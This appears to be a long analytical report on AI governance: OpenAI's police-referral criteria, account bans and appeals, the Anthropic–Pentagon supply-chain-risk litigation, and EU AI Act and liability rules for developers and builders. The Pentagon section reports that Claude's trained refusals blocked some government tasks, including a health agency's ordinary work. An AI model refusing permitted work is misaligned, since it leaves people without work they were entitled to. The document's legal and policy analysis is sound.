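OpenAI says it began revising its referral criteria with outside experts some months before O'Leary wrote to the minister on 26 February. Reviewers can now refer a user even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that, under the new criteria, OpenAI would report the account it banned in June 2025. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in OpenAI's automated systems. OpenAI declined to answer questions from Mother Jones about how it assesses cases under the new process, so outsiders have little evidence that it works beyond the company's own statements.

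Canada's federal government introduced Bill C-34 in June. The bill would require chatbot companies to act responsibly and to have crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). One safety advocate said its effectiveness would depend on details still to come. British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted (The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026)). In September she said she had asked for a Criminal Code change to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026)).

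Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), an analysis tabled in Parliament on 19 October, lists freedom of expression and protection from unreasonable searches among the constitutional rights the bill engages. A law that made companies pass private conversations to police would directly raise the issue of unreasonable searches, because the companies would partly be searching on the state's behalf.

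British Columbia is also suing OpenAI for damages and for an order changing how the company handles conversations that could lead to violence. On 7 December, OpenAI asked for the suits to be dismissed. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), the company argues that it does not have the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has. California's Supreme Court held in *Tarasoff* (1976) that a therapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person.

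The comparison with therapists is weak in some ways, because a therapist knows the patient and is trained to judge threats, while OpenAI serves hundreds of millions of strangers. But OpenAI's staff had read some of this user's conversations and considered calling the police, so the company knew far more about this user than about most. If the court accepts OpenAI's argument, reporting threats will remain largely the company's choice unless legislators change the law.

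The province's privacy commissioner is separately examining whether ChatGPT's use of personal information was appropriate, including the potential for its answers to influence behaviour. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not provide the information the office first requested. The commissioner opened an investigation in June and in September ordered the company to produce documents. OpenAI is challenging the order in court. The dispute shows that even a regulator with legal powers can struggle to find out how a developer handled a single user.

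### Where to set the threshold for calling the police

The best argument for a low reporting threshold is that usually only the developer can see warning signs in a chatbot conversation, whereas classmates may notice a threat on social media.

A low threshold would also send police to many harmless people. ChatGPT had more than 800 million users in early 2026. If OpenAI reported one in 100,000 of them in a year, police would receive more than 8,000 reports, many of them about novelists, frightened teenagers and people with violent thoughts they would never act on. Michael German, a former FBI agent quoted by Mother Jones, warns that this kind of monitoring produces many false alarms and that police have often mishandled the reports they receive. Futurism also describes concerns that armed officers may make a mental health crisis worse and that a malicious user could impersonate someone and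 type threats to get that person's home raided.

A developer could report some cases to threat assessment teams, so that armed officers are not the first response. These teams combine mental health and police expertise and gather information from schools, families and employers before deciding what to do. A developer sees only what the user types, so it is poorly placed to make that decision alone. Referring uncertain cases to such teams would let the developer set a lower threshold for reporting, though many places may not have these teams.

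Some attacks leave no time for human review or a report to police. The man accused of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University asked ChatGPT how to take the safety off a shotgun about three minutes before the attack, and received instructions. Even if a reviewer had seen the question immediately, police could not have arrived in time. Only a refusal could have helped, but the same question would have looked ordinary coming from a hunter.

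An AI industry source told Mother Jones that corporate accounts are also often "a total blind spot", because developers sell them with a promise to rarely look at the contents. A threat assessment specialist said that most of the half-dozen chatbot cases they had seen involved possible workplace violence.

Products built on the API make reporting harder still. If a hiring manager typed a threat against a colleague into the recruitment firm's tool, OpenAI might have the text and a scrambled user code, while the firm would have the manager's name but might never read the text. Police would need information from both companies, so the firm's contract with OpenAI would have to specify who calls the police and how quickly the other company must respond.

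### Mistaken closures and appeals

On 7 November 2026, some OpenAI users said they had lost their accounts, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026). The unverified reports covered free API accounts, shared team accounts and $200-a-month Pro subscriptions. Most of these users said they had received no email and learned of the closure when they tried to log in. One developer said they had lost years of saved chats.

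The reports don't show how many accounts OpenAI closed or why. OpenAI was banning networks of accounts for distillation at the time, and an account shared by several people can look like one run by a reseller, so some honest users may have been banned by mistake. Other users may have broken rules without knowing or admitting it.

OpenAI lets people appeal and says it reviews appeals "to confirm the outcome", but a review should also look for mistakes. Users need to know the reason for a ban to contest it, and people who got only a login message would have had little to respond to. A fair process would give the reason, assign the appeal to someone who did not make the first decision, and let users download their data in the meantime unless the data is itself dangerous or illegal.

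Delay matters more to a business. If OpenAI closed the recruitment firm's account by mistake on a Monday and restored it on Friday, employers would go without the tool for most of a week. The firm can prepare by keeping its own logs as evidence and testing another developer's model. Customers with zero data retention especially need their own logs, because OpenAI may have no stored text to re-examine.

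### What developers disclose about enforcement

Threat reports describe selected cases and do not show how often developers punish the wrong person. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) grades major developers on what they make public. Their average score fell from 58 out of 100 a year earlier to 40, and they were especially secretive about how people use their models after release. The index's criteria include whether a developer publishes an anonymised breakdown of queries, usage by country, the split between consumer and business use, and a process for outsiders to report flaws.

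Readers need those usage figures to interpret any count of bans. Ten thousand bans in a month would be a lot for a service with a million users and very few for one with 800 million. A developer would also need to publish how many people appealed, how many appeals succeeded and how many users it reported to police. In her letter, O'Leary committed OpenAI to work with Canada on transparency about police reports, but not about bans or appeals.

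Even complete figures on bans and appeals would leave some doubt about whether the bans were justified. If only 2% of appeals succeeded, the bans might be accurate, or staff might rarely reconsider them. An independent reviewer could check by examining a random sample of upheld bans, but the developer would have to let that reviewer see users' private conversations.

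## When a government customer rejects the developer's limits

Most customers who dislike a developer's rules either accept them or buy from someone else. In early 2026 the US military instead demanded that Anthropic drop two restrictions on the use of Claude. When Anthropic refused, the military declared the company a risk to national security. One federal court has ruled that the declaration was unlawful retaliation, and another has upheld a parallel decision that the military made under a different statute.

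### The two restrictions

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Anthropic had much less control over these models than over those it serves through its own API. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not read the military's prompts, alter a model after delivery or switch it off. A monitoring tool scored each prompt for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the tool could not block anything. Anthropic's only limits on military use were those in the contract and whatever it had trained into the model.

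The usage policy for the military was looser than the commercial one. For example, it allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could identify a target and launch a strike by itself. The Pentagon worked under these restrictions for about two years. During that time, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

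That autumn the Pentagon asked for a new clause letting it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could cause. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address.

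Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would either treat Claude as dangerous and designate the company a supply-chain risk, or treat Claude as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply it without restrictions.

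Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth made the formal designation under two statutes. Each statute has its own procedure for court challenges, so on 9 March Anthropic sued in both California and Washington.

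### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government did not dispute the second point. On motive, Lin relied largely on the government's own words. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "rhetoric" and "ideology" in his announcement. In a four-page memo that contained the government's entire rationale, Under Secretary Emil Michael listed the company's hostility "through the press" as one reason the risk had grown.

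The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the clause quietly. Lin found that it had not proved this. She pointed out that the two sides had negotiated respectfully in private for months, and that nobody in the government had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public.

She also rejected the government's security argument. Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. In court, the government retreated from the claim that Anthropic had a back door and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Yet on 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael had written to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, and the government later discussed using Anthropic's Mythos model. These talks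 do not prove bad faith on their own, since a government may want a good product from a company it distrusts, but they are harder to reconcile with a fear that Anthropic would sabotage its own software.

Lin did not order the Pentagon to buy Claude, and she stressed that it could choose any supplier. Her ruling did not cover the designation under the second statute. A week later, Michael announced that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

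### The appeals ruling

The challenge to the second designation went to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges were reluctant to manage military procurement during an active conflict. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

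The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) starts from the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk, which applies to "any person" who might "manipulate" how a product is built or runs in order to "deny" its use. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, explains that the majority gave these words their dictionary meanings. To manipulate something is to control it skilfully, and to deny something is to decline to allow it. Neither meaning requires a bad motive, so on this reading a company that trains a model to refuse certain tasks fits the definition.

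The majority then found enough evidence that the risk was real. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and these had stopped government users' tasks more than once. A dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work when needed.

Anthropic objected that it could not reach a model already in military hands. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports the majority's reasoning that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot stay on old versions forever. On this view, a developer's ordinary influence over its model is itself a security risk, even if the developer can't see the traffic or cut off users. A developer that serves the military through its own API has far more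 influence than Anthropic had here.

The worry about new versions has some basis, because refusals change between versions and no test covers everything a soldier might ask. But this is true of every developer's models, so it is a better argument for testing each version and keeping a second supplier than for excluding one company. The Pentagon and its cloud providers already test new Claude models before using them, and Lin noted that the government never explained why such tests would miss a hidden change.

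The two incidents are also weaker evidence than they first appear. The refusals that the government stressed in California involved a health agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the use of Claude in the military operation.

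Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that Congress meant deliberately subversive acts carried out by deception. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract. She wrote that, by the majority's logic, any contractor willing and able to enforce limits the Pentagon dislikes is certain to manipulate its own product. Bot Mutiny quotes her warning that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

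### Why the two courts disagreed

| | California court | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252, from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
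| Does this cover Anthropic? | No | Yes |
| Measures the court reviewed | The designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings | Exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain |
| Did the government punish speech? | Yes | No |

The wording of the statutes explains much of the disagreement. One statute refers to an "adversary", which is hard to apply to an American company that openly enforces its contract, while the other refers to a "person", which certainly includes such a company. According to Bot Mutiny, the D.C. Circuit said it did not disagree with Lin's reading of the older statute.

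The statutes do not explain the courts' disagreement about speech, because the same First Amendment applies in both. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's reasoning. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon had still kept giving it work. The talks also continued after Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of military AI in January 2026. The Pentagon acted only when he finally rejected the clause, so the judges concluded that the rejection was the cause. Lin, however, noted that Amodei had rejected the clause in a public statement one day before the punishment.

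The courts also assigned the burden of proof differently, which can decide a case when one event could have two causes. The D.C. Circuit required Anthropic to prove that its speech caused the exclusion. Once Anthropic had shown that speech was a substantial motive, Lin required the government to prove that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

The majority's explanation works best for the measure it reviewed, since a refused contract term is an obvious reason to stop buying from a supplier. It does not explain why Hegseth's announcement also barred a company that makes boots for the army, for example, from using Claude in its accounts department, which neither statute allows. Lin's finding of retaliation is most convincing for that wider ban.

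On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta supported the request. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words show which threats Congress had in mind. The request was apparently still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, predicted that the full court would probably grant it. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive.

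### OpenAI's terms for national security

OpenAI's terms for national security uses also require the company's approval, human judgement over the use of force, and limits on domestic surveillance. These terms largely overlap with Anthropic's two restrictions. The main difference is that Anthropic fixed its prohibitions in advance, while OpenAI's approval process lets it decide case by case. Outsiders also cannot tell from the public policy what a particular agency may do, because of exemptions and negotiated order forms.

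OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon at about the time the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. In a memo to staff that the news site The Information published, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater". Anthropic had just lost the work to OpenAI, so his judgment needs independent support.

Verifying that humans exercise judgement over the use of force is as hard as verifying that they review job applications. An officer who studies a proposed target for an hour and one who approves it in two seconds may send the model identical requests. On a classified network, the developer may not see the requests at all. OpenAI's terms could also expose it to the same treatment as Anthropic. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, any developer that trains its model to refuse some tasks can count as a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon must still find that excluding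 the developer is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, but the majority gave it wide latitude on both findings.

### Who should decide which uses are forbidden

The democratic argument for leaving the choice to the government is that voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but the public has no vote on Anthropic's usage policy. Thayer (2026) makes a practical argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, writing that a supplier creates uncertainty in operations when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a vital technology. Thayer also filed a brief on the government's side. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer answered at the appeals hearing that the government can decline to buy a product that doesn't meet its needs. That reply is persuasive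 while several developers sell comparable models, but less so if one is far ahead.

Amodei's two reasons call for different decision-makers. Whether Claude can reliably tell a soldier from a civilian is a factual question, and its developer knows a lot about how the model fails. The two sides could agree on tests and lift the restriction if a later model passed them. How closely a state may watch its own citizens is a political question, on which an AI company has no special authority. But allowing "all lawful uses" is a poor way to settle it when the law is out of date. For instance, a rule that lets officials read public posts may have seemed harmless because no agency could employ enough people to read them all. An agency with a capable model could read every one and build a file on each author. A company that forbids this protects people whom the law does not yet protect, but it has no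 electoral mandate to do so.

Civilian customers face the same difficulty, because whoever runs the servers decides what hospitals, newspapers and police forces may do with the model, and can change the rules at a few weeks' notice. Critics of structured access object that this concentrates power in a few companies. Competition and open-weight models reduce that power, as Hegseth implied when he mentioned his other suppliers, but less so if the leading developers all adopt the same rule.

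Shevlane answers that an independent body or a government could set the rules of access, and the developer's servers would then enforce them.

State control has its own danger, because a government is also a customer, and sometimes the one that most needs restraint. A government that sets the rules can exempt its own surveillance and deny access to its critics. Lin found that the US government had already punished Anthropic for criticising it, and had acted as a sovereign rather than as a customer. The government also has a say in who else may use the strongest models. It restricted access to Mythos in June and now reviews applications for Anthropic's highest cyber tier.

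Shevlane's proposal is safest when someone other than the agency buying a model decides how the agency may use it. A legislature could ban mass surveillance, with or without AI, and courts could enforce the ban whichever model the agency used. Anthropic would then not need a contract term to prevent such surveillance, and Hegseth could not avoid the ban by changing supplier.

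## How the law divides responsibility between developer and application builder

While the EU was still drafting its AI Act, *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (Engler and Renda, 2022) sorted the ways companies build and sell AI systems into seven types. One type, "restricted AI system access", describes every model API. The draft Act assumed that one company, the "provider", would build a system for a known purpose and be responsible for its safety. This assumption works for a face recognition service, whose seller decides what it is for, but works poorly when a customer uses a general-purpose model to build a high-risk product that the model's developer never planned.

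### Why neither company can comply alone

The draft required the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks, document it, and show that it was accurate and robust. Engler and Renda found that in several of their seven types, neither company could fully evaluate and alter the system to meet these duties. Over an API, the builder cannot inspect the model or use many of the usual methods for testing and repairing it. The builder also pays for each request, which discourages thorough testing. To run 10,000 pairs of CVs through the model ten times each, the recruitment firm would have to pay for 200,000 answers, and pay again to repeat the test whenever the developer changed the model. The developer could run the same test cheaply, but it doesn't know which jobs the employers advertise or what cut-offs they use.

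Engler and Renda therefore advised legislators to discourage API access for high-risk uses, but not to ban it. They suggested that the law either require developers to work closely with builders before and after a product goes on sale, or encourage developers to hand over the model itself with detailed documentation.

Handing over the model would let the builder test it properly, but the developer would lose its logs, its classifiers and its power to cut customers off. That loss is small for a CV-screening tool, since none of those controls can show whether a manager reads the CVs, but far too great for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Cooperation is therefore the better option for the most capable models, even though the builder must rely on the goodwill of a developer with thousands of other customers.

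### Sharing precautions: a worked example

Engler and Renda write that the law would ideally place responsibility on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can most effectively identify a risk and reduce it. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi set out this idea in 1970. Choosing only one company, as the idea seems to require, is right only if a second company's precautions would add too little to justify their cost.

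Suppose a hiring tool would cause an expected loss of 1,000 if nobody took precautions (the figures are invented). The developer can spend 100 on testing and correcting its model, and the builder can spend 50 on making managers review the results.

| Who takes precautions | Cost of precautions | Remaining expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Builder only | 50 | 700 | 750 |
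| Developer only | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Both | 150 | 280 | 430 |

If the law could require only one company to take precautions, it should choose the developer, even though the builder's precautions are cheaper. But the total cost is lowest when both act, because the builder's spending of 50 still prevents a loss of 120 after the developer has taken its precautions. This result depends on the two precautions catching different problems. If the errors managers could catch were mostly ones the developer had already removed, and the remaining loss with both precautions were 380, the total cost would be 530. Leaving all precautions to the developer would then be better.

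The way the companies share the remaining loss also affects whether each one acts. If each pays half, the builder saves 60 by spending 50, so it has a reason to act. If the developer pays 70%, the builder saves only 36 and will not act. In this example, both companies act only if the developer's share is between about 24% and 58%.

Courts and legislators rarely have such figures, so they need rougher criteria. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, proposes dividing duties according to control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. He argues that companies that train models should be responsible for transparency and safety, while those that adapt or use them should manage the risks of the particular use. Meyers and colleagues would make one company primarily responsible before a product goes on sale, to avoid duplicated work. They would spread duties more widely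 afterwards, when unexpected harms appear.

### Duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026, gives separate duties to the provider of a general-purpose model, the provider of an AI system and the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system in its work.

Model providers must document their models and give builders information about them. If a model is capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, its provider must also evaluate it, secure it against attack and report serious incidents. System providers have much heavier duties if their system is high-risk. They must manage its risks, complete a formal assessment before sale and monitor it afterwards.

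The amended AI Act defines a system provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The recruitment firm meets this definition because it sells its own tool. Under Article 25, other companies also become the provider of a high-risk system if they put their name on one, modify one substantially, or change the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

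| What happens | Who is the provider of the high-risk system |
|---|---|
| The recruitment firm sells its tool under its own name | The firm |
| An employer puts its own brand on the tool | The employer, though a contract can allocate the duties differently |
| An employer retrains the tool on its past hires and changes it substantially | The employer |
| An employer ranks applicants with a general chatbot whose maker clearly excludes hiring | Probably the employer |

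When Article 25 makes a new company the provider of a system, the original provider usually has to help that company. Under the amended Act, this help includes adequate technical documentation, warnings about known limitations and failures, and targeted access for testing.

Under a separate rule, a company that supplies part of a high-risk system, including a model, must agree in writing with the system's provider on what information, technical access and other help it will give. This is close to the cooperation that Engler and Renda wanted, and it would give the recruitment firm a reason to ask for free test requests or notice of model changes. But the Act leaves the details to negotiation, where a small firm has little power. The EU's AI Office may publish template contract terms, which would help, but companies would not have to use them.

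The think tank CERRE's *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) warns that a system's provider may be unable to identify all its suppliers, let alone contract with each one. For example, a firm that buys a model through a cloud company may have no contract with the developer. CERRE suggests passing information along existing contracts, so the cloud company would get it from the developer and give it to the firm. Only regulators would receive the most sensitive material.

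### What a ban on high-risk uses achieves

A developer can try to avoid these duties by forbidding high-risk uses. If the original provider has clearly forbidden turning its system into a high-risk one, it does not have to help a company that does so anyway. The rule on written agreements with suppliers has no such exception, but a developer that forbids a use is unlikely to sign an agreement to support it.

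A ban on high-risk uses has to match how the company sells the system. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's advertising promoted them, for instance by showing a manager using the system to rank job applicants. The guidelines are not binding, even once final, and the EU's Court of Justice has the last word on what the Act means.

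This paragraph could matter a great deal to OpenAI, whose usage policy allows its services to be used for high-stakes employment decisions if a person reviews them. On a strict reading, ChatGPT could itself count as a high-risk system, with OpenAI as its provider. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) sets out the opposite argument, that users define the system's purpose by choosing the specific use and so may take on the provider's duties. The draft weakens that argument for any company that sets few or no limits on use. It concerns complete systems such as ChatGPT, so it would not make OpenAI the provider of the recruitment firm's tool.

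In May 2022 the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, had proposed a much stricter rule. Developers of general-purpose systems would have had to meet many of the high-risk duties themselves if their systems could become part of a high-risk product. They could avoid this by explicitly excluding all high-risk uses, but the exclusion would not count if they had sufficient reason to think that people might misuse the system. They would also have to act on any statistically significant trends of misuse they found. Engler and Renda noted that this would be easier for developers with an API than for those who publish their models, because an API lets developers cut off users.

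Under that draft, a developer could not have relied on a ban on hiring uses if it could see from its logs that thousands of customers were scoring CVs. The adopted Article 25 has no such condition. If a developer forbids hiring uses and a builder ignores the ban, the builder can therefore be left with all the provider's duties and no right under that article to the developer's help. Applicants may be worse off, because the builder is then responsible for the tool's safety but is less able than the developer to test the model.

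Engler and Renda questioned the Council's approach because they doubted that even a responsible, well-funded developer could foresee and document every possible use of its model. They also thought that assessing each foreseeable use separately might be impossible. A rule that required developers to act only on prohibited uses they found through their own monitoring would avoid much of this difficulty.

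### Fine-tuning

A builder that fine-tunes a model rarely changes it enough to become the provider of a new model. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that, under the Commission's test, the builder becomes a model provider only if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The main indicator is whether the changes used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original model.

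Hardly any builder will reach that level. Suppose a developer used 3 × 10²⁵ calculations to train a model with 100 billion weights, so the threshold is 10²⁵ calculations. Training the model further on 500,000 CVs of 2,000 tokens each would take about 6 × 10²⁰ calculations, at six calculations per weight per token. The recruitment firm would have to repeat this training more than 16,000 times to reach the threshold.

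The amount of computing used is also a poor measure of the danger. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research in which fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as a model's original training. The research covered a range of techniques, including fine-tuning, and many of them improved test results as much as training with more than five times the computing would have.

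The Act does not specify who is responsible for a builder's changes below the threshold. Orrick infers that the original provider is, unless the builder markets the model under its own name. The Act does not require the builder to tell the developer what it changed, so Orrick advises developers to put that duty in their contracts, along with audit rights and limits on fine-tuning. A developer that hosts the model can check for changes itself, but one that has published the weights may never learn that a new version exists.

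Williams and colleagues expect regulators will need to make the original developers limit the risks of later modifications. They would add direct rules for builders only where builders could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. A regulator could not closely supervise every builder, which supports these priorities. Microsoft's service for OpenAI models, which lets customers modify the models, grew from over 1,000 organisations to over 18,000 during 2023.

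### The recruitment tool under the Act

The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The July amendments postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems used in fields such as employment and education, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The rules will apply to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028.

A system already on the market when the rules start is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. The recruitment firm may find it hard to keep this exemption because it must switch to a new version of the model when the developer retires the old one. It is unclear whether that switch counts as a significant design change.

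Once the rules apply to its tool, the firm must assess the risk of discrimination and complete the formal assessment before it sells the tool. It will need the developer's documentation for this, but it cannot rely on the developer's tests alone, because they may not have involved any CVs.

Employers have duties of their own as deployers. They must follow the firm's instructions, assign trained and competent people to oversee the tool, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. They must also tell applicants that they are using it. A public employer, such as a state hospital, must assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights before first using it, but most private employers do not have to.

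These duties cover conduct that the developer cannot see. The Act requires the employer to oversee the system, and an authority can ask the employer for its records. If the employer's software rejects every applicant who scores below 6 and nobody competent supervises it, the employer is breaking the law even if the developer and the firm have met their own duties.

The Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so a discriminatory result may also count as one, and the employer would then have to report it. The firm's written agreement with the developer could require the firm to pass such reports on.

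### Product liability in the EU

The AI Act sets duties but gives a rejected applicant no compensation. An injured person has to bring a civil claim to get it. EU law has let consumers claim for damage from defective products since 1985, and the EU updated the rules in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. Member states must write the new Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that go on the market after that date.

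The Directive treats software as a product, even when customers use it over the internet. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but doesn't have to prove that the company was careless.

The Directive covers only certain kinds of damage, mainly death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to private property. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) stresses that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for injuries to people but not for money the agent loses. A rejected job applicant who has lost only a salary therefore has no claim under the Directive and must rely on discrimination law or another national rule.

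A health application fits the Directive better. Suppose a company builds one on a model API, and the application tells a patient to take a dangerous dose. The builder is the manufacturer of the application, and the model is a component. The patient can sue the builder, and can also sue the developer if a defect in the model made the application defective. The claim against the developer also requires that the model was integrated within the builder's control, meaning that the builder integrated it or agreed to its integration. A builder that wrote its software to call the developer's API clearly meets this condition.

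The developer has a defence if the fault lay in the application's design or in the builder's instructions for the component. If the builder gave the model a standing instruction never to mention maximum doses, the developer would probably argue that this instruction caused the injury. To prove it, the developer would need a record of the instruction, which it may not have if the builder uses zero data retention.

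Control also affects how long a company remains liable. A manufacturer can usually avoid liability for a defect that arose after the product went on sale. It loses this defence if the defect came from software or updates still within its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. A developer that hosts a model can change it for every customer at once, so it will struggle to argue that a later defect was beyond its control. A developer whose model runs on other people's machines has a better argument, because it cannot force anyone to install a correction.

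If the developer and the builder are both liable, the patient can recover the full amount from either. Suppose a court awards €200,000 and the builder has only €50,000. The patient can collect the remaining €150,000 from the developer, which then has to try to recover it from the bankrupt builder. This rule protects patients when a small builder cannot pay, and it gives the developer a financial reason to check whom it supplies.

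The Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discussed the gaps this left, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility among several companies. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that by late October lawmakers were divided over whether to bring liability rules back.

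### Negligence and product claims in the United States

In the United States, people who sue AI companies over injuries rely largely on state law. A negligence claim requires proof that the company owed the claimant a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the harm. A product liability claim focuses on a defect in the product's design or warnings, so the claimant must first persuade the court that the AI service is a product.

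In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot on the Character.AI application, killed himself. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims go ahead where they concerned the application's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The judge also refused, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

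The judge also let Garcia pursue claims against Google as the maker of a component, because she alleged that Google had taken a substantial part in integrating its models into the application. A developer that only sells standard API access is much less involved in integration, though it could still face a claim that the model itself was defective. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether either company was liable.

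A Georgia court reached a different result on a defamation claim in *Walters v. OpenAI*, also in May 2025. ChatGPT had falsely stated that a radio host was accused of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company had worked to reduce such errors and had warned users about them, so the host had not shown negligence. A warning suited that case because the reader was a journalist who could check the answer and did not believe it. In hiring, a warning to managers protects applicants only if the managers act on it.

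For the recruitment firm, *Mobley v. Workday* is a closer comparison. Derek Mobley says that employers using Workday's screening software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, and he alleges discrimination by race, age and disability. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had handed it part of the job of choosing applicants. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim. Neither ruling found that Workday had discriminated. On this reasoning, a firm that sells CV screening cannot escape liability just by blaming the employers, but the developer of the underlying model is further from liability because no employer has asked it to choose applicants.

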